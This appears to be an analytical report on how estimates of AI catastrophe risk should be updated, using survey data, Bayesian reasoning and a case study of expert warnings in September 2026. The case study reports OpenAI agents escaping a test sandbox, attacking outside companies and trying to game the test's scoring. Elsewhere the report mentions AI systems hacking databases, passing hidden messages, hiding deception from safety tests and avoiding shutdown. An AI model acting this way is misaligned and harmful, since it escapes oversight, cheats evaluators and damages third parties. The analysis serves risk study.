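| 2016 | 45 | 41% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 37 | 41% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| 2023 | 24 | 54% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| 2024 | 18 | 63% | 6.3% | 9.8% |

The constant rate is a simplification, but it fits one other result reasonably well. For 2023 it implies a 10% chance of arrival within 3.6 years, and the researchers gave 2027 as the date for a 10% chance.

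Between 2022 and 2024, the earlier expected arrival of advanced AI should have raised an estimate of the risk up to 2050 by about half and an estimate of the risk over the next 100 years by about 15%. It should not have changed an estimate that already assumes advanced AI arrives.

The AI Impacts surveys don't include a risk question with a 2050 deadline, so they can test only the prediction that earlier arrival alone has little or no effect on a conditional estimate. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected arrival date moved 12 years closer. On the five-outcome question, which is conditional on arrival, the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell. These results fit the prediction in that neither figure rose, but the prediction doesn't explain why the mean fell.

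The direct question has no time limit, yet the mean answer rose from 16.2% to 18.3% between 2023 and 2024. Even if respondents had considered only the next 100 years, earlier arrival would have raised the mean to just 16.8%. The other 1.5 points must have come from a higher conditional risk, different respondents or chance.

Researchers' expectations about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived were also fairly stable. In both 2016 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of its arrival.

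The arrival date depends heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2136 when asked in 2016, 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. With the 2098 date, the chance of arrival by 2050 is 22% instead of 63%, so a 10% conditional risk gives a total of 2.2% instead of 6.3%. The two parts of the split therefore need to come from questions about the same kind of AI.

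Questions with several deadlines provide a better test, because forecasters who come to expect powerful AI sooner should raise their estimates for the nearest dates by the largest factor. Superforecasters' median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was ten times as high in the 2026 LEAP survey as in the 2022 tournament, but their median was only about a fifth higher for 2050 and an eighth higher for 2100. These changes are consistent with superforecasters now expecting powerful AI sooner, although the two groups were not the same.

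### Less time to prepare

The calculations so far assume that conditional risk stays the same when the forecast arrival date moves closer. A common reply is that the risk should rise, because an earlier date leaves less time for safety work. Portfolio makes this point about the AI Impacts dates, which were 45 years away in 2016 and 18 in 2024.

If the researcher in the first example accepts this argument and raises her conditional risk from 10% to 12%, her estimate for 2050 becomes 80% × 12% = 9.6%. By the Kitagawa formula, 2.2 points of the 3.6-point rise come from earlier arrival and 1.4 from the lost time. Her undated estimate also rises, from 9.5% to 11.4%, so shorter timelines could be the cause even when answers to undated questions rise.

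LEAP's experts also thought that having less time to prepare adds to the danger, but their estimates don't show by how much. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Suppose highly capable AI is certain to arrive by 2100 in the rapid scenario. If it has a 20% chance of arriving in the slow scenario, the risk of catastrophe if it arrives is 10% in both, and the difference in the chance of arrival explains the whole gap. If it has an 80% chance, the risk if it arrives is only 2.5% in the slow scenario, and rapid progress makes the technology four times as dangerous. The panel could settle this by estimating the chance of arrival in the slow scenario.

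An earlier date may also have advantages, because safety researchers can learn more from systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and a smaller accident may lead governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panellists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

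### Updating in odds

For evidence about conditional risk, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, as in the calculation for the researcher and his three colleagues. Going from 5% to 10% takes a ratio of about 2.1, which a finding would have if it were 42% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 20% likely in a safe one.

The same evidence should move people by different amounts, depending on where they start:

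| Starting estimate | After a finding with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 | After an equally strong reassuring finding (0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 35% | 11% |
| 50% | 68% | 32% |

Someone who goes from 1% to 10% after reading about a test result is treating it as much stronger evidence than someone who goes from 5% to 10%. The first person's update implies a likelihood ratio of 11.

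News about arrival is usually weak evidence by this measure. When the researcher raised her probability of arrival by 20 percentage points, her risk estimate rose from 6% to 8%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

The rule also applies when an expected finding fails to appear. In the example with 42% and 20%, the chance of not seeing the finding is 58% in the dangerous world and 80% in the safe one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.58/0.80, or about 0.73. A person whose estimate was 5% should then lower it to 3.7%.

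One can also work backwards from a stated update to the beliefs behind it. The sceptics in the 2023 debate thought METR was about 1% likely to find a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, and that this would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Those numbers imply that they thought the finding was 10% likely if a catastrophe was coming and 1% likely otherwise. They would have regarded it as strong evidence, but they also thought there was a 90% chance that METR would not find such a model even if a catastrophe was coming.

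### Evidence about capability

METR measures progress by task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's panel gave median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

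A new result should change an estimate only if it differs from what the person expected. The experts' forecast already implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. If it reaches 3.4 hours by December, the median expert should barely revise their estimated chance of arrival, even though journalists could truthfully call the result a record. A horizon of ten hours should raise that estimate, and one of two hours should lower it.

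The same result can surprise one group more than another. The median forecast for when AI models would reach an 80% success rate on eight-hour software tasks was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. If a model reached that level in 2028, the public would have the most reason to revise its expectations.

Task horizons are less informative for the most capable models. METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart in May 2026 and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model can also get better at the benchmark's software tasks without improving as much at other work.

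AI systems greatly speeding up AI research would be a more direct sign of early arrival. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this would lead to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power don't grow. The paper describes each link in this process by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

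In their basic model, better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements both directly and by making AI systems more useful as researchers. Progress accelerates by itself if the direct elasticity plus the product of the elasticities along the AI route is greater than 1. Suppose, with invented values, that the direct elasticity is 0.3, the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms is 0.8, and the elasticity of research with respect to capability is 0.5. The total is then 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, and progress would slow down without more researchers or computing power. If the elasticity of research with respect to capability were 0.9 instead, the total would be 1.02 and progress would accelerate by itself.

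Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents appeared. This rough calculation is evidence that the acceleration has not yet begun. But the figure has been rising, so people who had assumed that AI contributes little to research should now expect the acceleration sooner. Even if the figure passed 15%, shortages of electricity or money could still slow progress.

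### Whether past forecasts were too cautious

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked their forecasts of scores on three AI benchmarks and of whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. For the Olympiad result, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

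The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely under the experts' view of AI progress as under the superforecasters' view. Based on this result alone, someone who had given the two views equal weight should now give the experts' view 79% of the weight.

Accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions wasn't correlated with beliefs about existential risk, so the superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress don't show that the experts' higher risk estimates were right. A person can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about how dangerous it will be. But the underestimates do give superforecasters a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, and so to raise their estimates of the risk by a given date.

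Short-run forecasts may not distinguish people who expect high-level machine intelligence early from those who expect it late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasters who expected it by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that their accuracy was similar. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Progress in 2025 was therefore weak evidence about which group is right.

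### Evidence about behaviour and alignment

Evidence that AI systems disobey or deceive people affects estimates of the risk if advanced AI arrives, so it can change a forecast just as much when the forecaster is already certain that such AI will arrive. In a recent example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to solve a problem, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

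How far such an incident should move an estimate depends on whether it would also have been likely in a safe world. If one person thinks such an incident was 90% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 75% likely in a safe one, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and an estimate of 5% should rise to about 6%. If another person thinks the probabilities were 40% and 10%, the ratio is 4, and the same estimate should rise to about 17%. The two can agree on every detail of the incident and still disagree about how far it should move an estimate. To avoid hindsight bias, researchers should ask for these probabilities before an incident happens.

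One incident can also affect several parts of an estimate in different directions. In the forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42. Here's why*, the writer became less confident that intelligence leads to moral behaviour, because more capable AI systems had still done things that they admitted were wrong, such as hacking databases and sending each other hidden messages. The writer called this evidence fairly weak. Over the same year, they became more optimistic that people would notice and stop a dangerous system before it took over.

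Progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, should lower the conditional risk. Lowering an estimate from 10% back to 5% requires a finding about 2.1 times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one. Carlsmith suggests developments that could reassure a worried person, including progress in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), training methods that let people supervise AI behaviour they can't fully understand, and an absence of deception.

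Some apparently good results provide almost no evidence of safety. A deceptive model that recognises a safety test may behave just as well as a safe one, which would make the likelihood ratio close to 1. A test would be more informative if one team trained hidden goals into some models and another team looked for them without knowing which models had them. If success were 60% likely in a safe world and 30% likely in a dangerous one, succeeding should lower a risk estimate from 5% to 2.6%. The result would be weaker evidence if the method worked only on models much less capable than those people worry about.

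People who count bad results as evidence must count good ones too. If finding deception would raise an estimate, a careful search that finds none should lower it. Carlsmith recalls hearing somebody make the mistake of ignoring this in 2018, when they said they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort.

### Why nobody should expect their own estimate to rise

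If someone who puts the risk at 5% expects next year's evidence to raise their estimate to 8% on average, their estimate should already be 8%. A contributor to the forum discussion *But… Why would p(doom) move like Brownian motion* describes a rational estimate as a martingale, a quantity whose expected change is always zero.

Under this rule, someone can expect their estimate to rise, as long as the average expected change is zero. In an example from 2023, Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be frighteningly capable. They would put the risk at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so their present estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. They expect an 80% chance of raising that estimate by 8 points and a 20% chance of lowering it by 32 points, so the expected change is 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 32 = 0.

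The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Someone whose estimate is 5% can't think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever reach 10%. If they thought it 60% likely, their present estimate would have to be at least 0.6 × 10% = 6%. In general, a rational person should put the chance of their estimate ever reaching *x* times its current value at no more than 1/*x*.

Some people who think the risk is small should still expect to become a little more worried. Katja Grace gave Carlsmith the example of a boat on a river that is 80% likely to have a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, it is 10% likely to be big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there isn't, they will pass a sign saying so after one mile. The passengers can be 80% sure that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

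Highly capable AI may be like the waterfall. Someone who thinks it will probably arrive and probably be safe should expect to worry more as it gets closer and less once it turns out to be harmless. But the boat passengers' estimate rises by only two points. If they jump to 50% when they see no sign, they must have learned something else about the waterfall, or their earlier estimate was wrong.

Carlsmith thinks he and many others made this second kind of mistake, because they knew in the abstract that AI would improve but were not frightened until they used the new models. In one of his examples, a person says in advance that a frighteningly capable model would bring their estimate to 20%, but then gives 50% when such a model appears. The 30-point difference can't come from learning that the model is capable, because the person already assumed that when they gave the 20% figure.

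Survey organisers could look for this mistake by asking panel members what risk estimate they would give if a model reached a certain capability level by a certain date. If a model did reach it by then, the organisers could ask the same people for their current estimate. If the later estimates were higher on average, either other evidence had arrived or people had underestimated how strongly they would react.

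Someone who finds they have made this mistake should not keep their old number just to be consistent. Carlsmith considers it possible that he has received enough worrying evidence to justify more than doubling his 5% estimate, but also that the 5% was wrong to begin with. If the 5% was wrong, his revised estimate could be an improvement even if little had changed in the world.

### The movement test

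A rational person's estimate can go up and down, but it shouldn't do so endlessly without the person becoming more certain. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin turned this idea into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence people saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in an estimate. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability, so uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

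For example, suppose someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both will be heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Result | Chance | Estimate | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 25% | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Heads, then tails | 25% | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125 |
| Tails first | 50% | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |

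The average movement is 0.5 × 0.3125 + 0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.1875. The person ends up certain of the answer, so uncertainty also falls by 0.1875.

An ordinary rise in one person's risk estimate can't fail the test, because it shows only one of the ways the estimate could have changed. If someone goes from 5% to 10%, the movement is 0.0025 and their uncertainty increases from 0.0475 to 0.09. This can be rational, even though they have changed their mind and become less certain. Suppose the evidence had been equally likely to lower their estimate to 0%. The movement would again have been 0.0025, but uncertainty would have fallen by 0.0475. Across the two possibilities, the average reduction in uncertainty is (0.0475 − 0.0425)/2 = 0.0025, which equals the average movement.

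Even a long series of increases in an estimate can be rational. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If he has three weeks left and a 50% chance of a gaffe each week, his chance of winning starts at 12.5%. As long as he makes no gaffe, an observer should raise their estimate each week, to 25%, then 50%, then 100%.

A single change in one person's estimate is suspicious only if it is extreme. A rational person at 5% has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 100%, so Augenblick and Rabin note that such a jump would be enough to reject rationality at the usual statistical threshold. A rise to 50% would not be enough, because a rational person starting at 5% could have up to a 10% chance of reaching it.

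The test is more useful with many estimates. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their estimates moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, as one would expect if they overreacted to news or forgot what they knew before.

AI risk estimates are poorly suited to the test because they are low and change little. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test's main version only on data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 1,200 changes from 5% to 10%. Those changes would also have to be independent, but members of an AI panel respond to much of the same news.

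Forecasters who moved their estimates unusually far on one event tended to do the same on others, so overreaction seems to be a fairly stable trait. An organiser may be able to use this indirectly, by measuring overreaction on questions that have already resolved and then checking whether the members who overreact most are also the ones who raise their AI risk estimates after a burst of news.

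## Applying every check to September 2026

The movement test requires many estimates from the same people, but most of the researchers who spoke about extinction in September 2026 gave only one. The other checks still apply, but they are hard to apply here because several events came close together. AI agents had attacked outside companies in July, OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model on 3 September, and five days later a resignation put AI risk in the headlines.

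### What happened, and when

| Date in 2026 | Evidence about AI systems | Statements, news and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents escape a test and attack Hugging Face | More than 1,250 AI researchers and executives call for a way to slow AI development |
| August | METR and Redwood Research report on the attack | Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20% on CNN; OpenAI pauses training of its latest models for two weeks |
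| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra | |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces an AI-generated solution to a famous mathematical problem | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic; Evan Hubinger replies with "greater than 10%" |
| Same week | | Hinton and Paul Christiano support the warning; Dario Amodei calls for slower development |
| 13–15 September | | Public First polls six countries for Politico |
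| Late September | | Geoffrey Irving's and Neel Nanda's estimates appear in the press |
| 1–9 October | | Cybernews surveys 103 AI researchers |
| 23 October | | Alex Turner gives odds of one in three |

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. They took data from two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. METR and Redwood investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and those that joined the attack were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat.

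Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and his thread received more than 170 million views within days, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and added his own estimate. McGreevy (2026) reported the estimate the next morning in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

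### The same question and the same people

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes the experts' percentages as "different numbers on the same claim". The claims look less alike when each estimate appears with its outcome, time horizon and condition.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
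| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None | 10–20% in August 2026 and December 2024 |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk", no number | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | None | 20% and 46% in 2023, for other outcomes and a different horizon |
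| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None | None | None reported |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None | None | None reported |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | None reported |
| Alex Turner | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None | None reported |

Coxon isn't in the table because he described what his colleagues believe and gave no probability of his own.

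Checking the question rules out treating the seven statements as a trend, because only Hubinger, Hinton and Turner answered roughly the same one. Turner's figure, which comes from the tabloid RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), is more than three times Hinton's. Because the two figures come from different people, it would be misleading for a journalist to put them in date order and report that the estimated chance of extinction within ten years had tripled in about six weeks.

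Hinton is the only one of the seven with an earlier figure close enough to compare. His 10% within a decade would be a clear rise if the 10–20% he gave in December 2024 covered 30 years, which is uncertain. He repeated the range on CNN on 12 August, and Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported it as his "p(doom)", with no end date. Hinton may not have changed his mind, because someone who puts the total risk at 10–20% can also accept 10% for the next ten years if they expect at least half of the danger to come in that decade.

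Christiano's statement sounds more like a change. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano "now sees" a meaningful risk in the very near term, which suggests that he didn't before. But his 2023 figures covered the ten years after powerful AI is built, so they don't show what he thought about the near term. If he now expects powerful AI sooner, his estimate of the near-term risk would rise even if his 20% and 46% stayed the same.

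The seven people's estimates may have changed between June and September, but their statements don't prove a rise.

### Who chose to speak

Even if nobody's opinion had changed since 2024, many researchers could have made statements like these. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question (about 760) put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% (about 390) put it at 25% or more. A few of them speaking publicly would be enough to produce a month of headlines. Most respondents were asked about extinction with no time limit, so the survey doesn't show how many would have given 10% for a single decade.

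Hubinger's figure is high even for a specialist. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in May and June, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least five times that probability to a worse outcome over a shorter period.

Companies may also tend to hire people who are already worried about AI. Dnes.bg's *От страх до пълни глупости* relays an argument from Business Insider that AI researchers tend to come from universities and want to do good, so a company such as Anthropic recruits them by saying that AI is dangerous and their help is needed. A person who found that message silly would be less likely to join. If the argument is right, an Anthropic employee who gives a high estimate may have held it before taking the job.

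Researchers who disagreed spoke too, but usually without giving a number. Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, called the risk low but impossible to rule out, according to Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken*. Scribner quotes Yann LeCun calling AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Neither statement can go into an average of percentages, so any average of the September statements will be too high. The check on who spoke therefore shows that the statements can't be used to estimate what researchers in general believe.

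### The shared 10% figure

10% appears in three of the seven estimates. Amodei's older range of 10–25% starts there, and 10% was also the median in the long-delayed AI Impacts results that came out the same month. Some of this agreement has a common source, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears.

In September, BBC Newsnight asked Hinton about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He replied that it didn't seem unreasonable, adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He was judging the figure that Hubinger had just made famous rather than arriving at 10% by himself. A listener who starts at 5% and treats each man's 10% as independent evidence would end up at 19%, by the same odds calculation as for the researcher and his three colleagues. Counting the two as one piece of evidence gives 10%.

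Another 10% in the news that month had a different meaning. In June the University of Queensland (2026) announced that the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* lists probabilities from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. In the survey, a cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, but Scribner printed a chart of the results in an article about AI killing everyone. A reader could easily conclude that the experts were more worried than Hubinger, since they gave a similar figure for a period half as long.

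"Over 10%" and "at least 10%" are also minimums. Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and he might have given 10% or 30% if an interviewer had pressed him for one number. Anchoring is a poor explanation for Turner's one in three, Irving's 50% and Williams's 70%, which are far from the published figure. Under this check, we can't count every 10% as a separate opinion, but copying doesn't explain the whole episode.

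### News volume

Heavy news coverage directly prompted some of the statements. The BBC interviewed Hinton about extinction because Hubinger's post was in the news, and Hinton's answer then became news. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) remarks, with slight exaggeration, that hardly a day passed without an industry expert warning about AI. A count of such warnings depends on how often journalists asked as well as how worried the experts were.

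The coverage can't explain opinions that people had already recorded. Hinton gave his estimate of 10–20% four weeks before Coxon resigned, the 272 experts had answered by June, and the AI Impacts respondents answered in 2024. The volume of news could explain why Hinton repeated his concern, but he already had it before the coverage.

### New evidence, and the gap between July and September

The July attack is evidence about how AI systems behave, so it bears on how dangerous advanced AI would be if it arrived. The news from early September was mostly about capability. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The solution had reportedly taken as many as 10,000 agents. Hubinger considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself,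 which he said was "happening faster than we thought".

Capability news should raise estimates for a fixed period, such as Hubinger's and Turner's, and have little effect on estimates with no end date, such as Irving's and Nanda's. Earlier figures from all four would show whether that happened.

The attack was public by the end of July, more than five weeks before the surge in numerical estimates began on 8 September. If the attack had been enough to prompt those estimates, they should have appeared in late July or August. People did express concern publicly in those weeks. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter whose signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI. But the letter gave no probability of extinction, and Hinton's figure on CNN was the one he had been giving since 2024, so the attack can't have set off the September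 surge by itself.

The gap doesn't show that the attack left people's estimates unchanged. METR and Redwood didn't publish their findings until late August, and some researchers may have waited for the details before making up their minds. Others may have raised their estimates in July but kept quiet until a colleague spoke up. Employees of AI companies also see results before the public does, so Hubinger may have been reacting to evidence outsiders didn't have. A new model and a mathematical announcement also came out in the same few days as the resignation.

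A measurement in late August would have helped separate the effect of the July attack from that of the September news. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 5% in June. She judges the July attack 1.5 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, which raises her estimate to 7.3%. She then judges the September news 1.4 times as likely in the first world, which raises it to 10%. Someone who asked her only in June and September would see her estimate double and could credit the whole rise to either Coxon or the rogue agents.

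### Measurements on both sides of the episode

An event study needs the same question before and after the news. The surveys closest to the episode fall on one side or the other:

| Survey | Before 8 September | After 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 19 May to 10 June | – |
| National security experts | Published 2 September | – |
| Data for Progress, US voters | Probably early September | – |
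| Public First for Politico, six countries | – | 13–15 September |
| CBS News, US adults | – | Published 18 September |
| Cybernews, AI researchers | – | 1–9 October |

Repeating the institute's panel questions would be the best way to fill the gap, because the same people could answer again. The change in their answers would show the combined effect of everything since June, including the July attack.

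The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of national security experts, appeared six days before Coxon's resignation. A majority of the experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. If they answered after the July attack, repeating the survey would isolate the effect of September's events better than the panel could. But the result could change because the experts' tolerance changed, even if their estimate of the risk stayed the same.

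Two polls of the general public show how a difference in questions can look like a change in opinion. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll in which 68% supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The results came out the day after Coxon resigned, so most respondents had probably answered before they heard of him. A few days later, Public First asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries whether to pause AI development or continue for the sake of its benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Public First's mention of what people would give up is a more likely reason for the lower support than a change in opinion. On one chart, though, American support for a pause would appear to have fallen by at least 17 points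 during the most alarming week of AI news in years.

Public First also found that 55% to 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Neither result comes with an earlier one for comparison. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans about AI ending the human race, but its previous national figure dates from June 2025. A comparison with September 2026 would therefore cover 15 months that included model releases, a midterm campaign and the week of the resignation.

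Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, could provide a better series because its forecasters can revise their answers at any time. A researcher would take a question on AI catastrophe that was open throughout and compare its forecasts from late June, late August and late September. They would include only people who had forecast on all three dates, since a burst of news may attract new forecasters who are more worried than the regulars. Metaculus's better-known questions about when general AI will arrive would show only changes in expected timing.

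### The researcher surveys that followed

Sandle reported on 7 November that more than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI. This is almost certainly the Cybernews survey of 103 researchers. Playtech reports that 39.2% of them wanted slower development and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, a total of 54.9%, and both reports mention self-improving AI.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten respondents to the Cybernews survey gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. In the closest earlier result, the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 41% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The share looked about the same as three years earlier, even a month after the most intense coverage AI risk had ever had.

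This counts slightly against a large jump in researchers' estimates. The evidence is weak because a share of about 42% among 103 people has a standard error of nearly five points, so the true figure could easily have been 35% or 50%. The samples and definitions also differ.

Rogue AI was less prominent in the answers of Cybernews's respondents than in the headlines. Only 20.4% named misaligned AI as the greatest danger of the next ten years, while 37.9% named human misuse and 28.2% named effects on society such as concentrated power. The news may still have increased the share who named misaligned AI, but only a comparison with an earlier survey could show that.

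The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a more precisely defined question, how likely it is that before 2050 advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others considered the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give an estimate.

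Three very high answers out of 50 aren't a sign of new alarm. At least one in 20 AI Impacts respondents gave 70% or more in 2023, and at that rate a sample of 50 would include two or three such people. The professors work at the same university and may have influenced one another. Svenska Dagbladet's survey is good evidence that Nordic experts disagree, and the newspaper could measure change by asking the same 50 people again, including those who declined to give a number.

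### The sceptics' reading

Some sceptics suspect a commercial motive behind the warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI both expected to sell shares to the public soon, and Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report, mentions the suspicion that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in. The L.A. Times gives another possible motive, that the leading companies want regulation that keeps out new competitors.

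The timing fits this explanation, but investors' reactions don't. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital has invested in both companies, dismissed the fears as complete nonsense, and according to Dnes.bg, people on Wall Street couldn't understand why staff would say such things just before a record share sale. According to Yeni Akit's *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks". That is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies warn investors of possible dangers partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

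Several of the people who spoke had something to lose by it or had no financial interest in raising concern. Coxon gave up his job and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June, where his job had been to think about how to prevent such a catastrophe. Earlier surveys also provide evidence against a financial motive. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, academics, who have less to gain from a share sale, had the same median risk estimate as industry researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the two groups were also about equally likely to raise existential risk in the separate survey where about 3% of researchers did so.

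Other sceptics reject the numbers themselves. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called them "absolutely unscientific". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?* that it must be possible to disprove a scientific claim. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project responds with a scenario in which a much more capable system tricks someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that making such a virus would be so easy, and compares it to building with Lego without instructions.

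Hinton partly agrees with the critics. On CNN he called such probabilities "a wild guess" based on gut feeling. If so, mood and recent headlines can probably shift them by several points, which is a reason to distrust small changes. But someone can reject the percentages and still accept the evidence. In July, Abbass himself called the attack on Hugging Face a "seismic shift in cybersecurity" and urged governments to act.

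### A verdict on each explanation

Explanations for the September statements need to be rated separately from explanations for a possible rise in people's own estimates. An explanation is "strong" if the dates and statements support it better than any rival, and "moderate" if they support a rival about equally well.

| Explanation | The September statements | A rise in people's own estimates |
|---|---|---|
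| Willingness to speak | Strong. Hinton, Christiano and Turner were already concerned, and colleagues backed Coxon within days | Doesn't apply, because private estimates stay the same |
| News attention | Strong. The numbers began with the resignation, and the BBC put the 10% to Hinton | Plausible for the public, given the headline experiments; untested for researchers |
| New evidence | Moderate. Hubinger cited faster self-improvement, but the July attack alone didn't start the surge | Moderate for specialists such as Christiano; nobody has measured its size |
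| Composition | Strong for the high level, because worried people and safety staff were more likely to speak | Doesn't apply |
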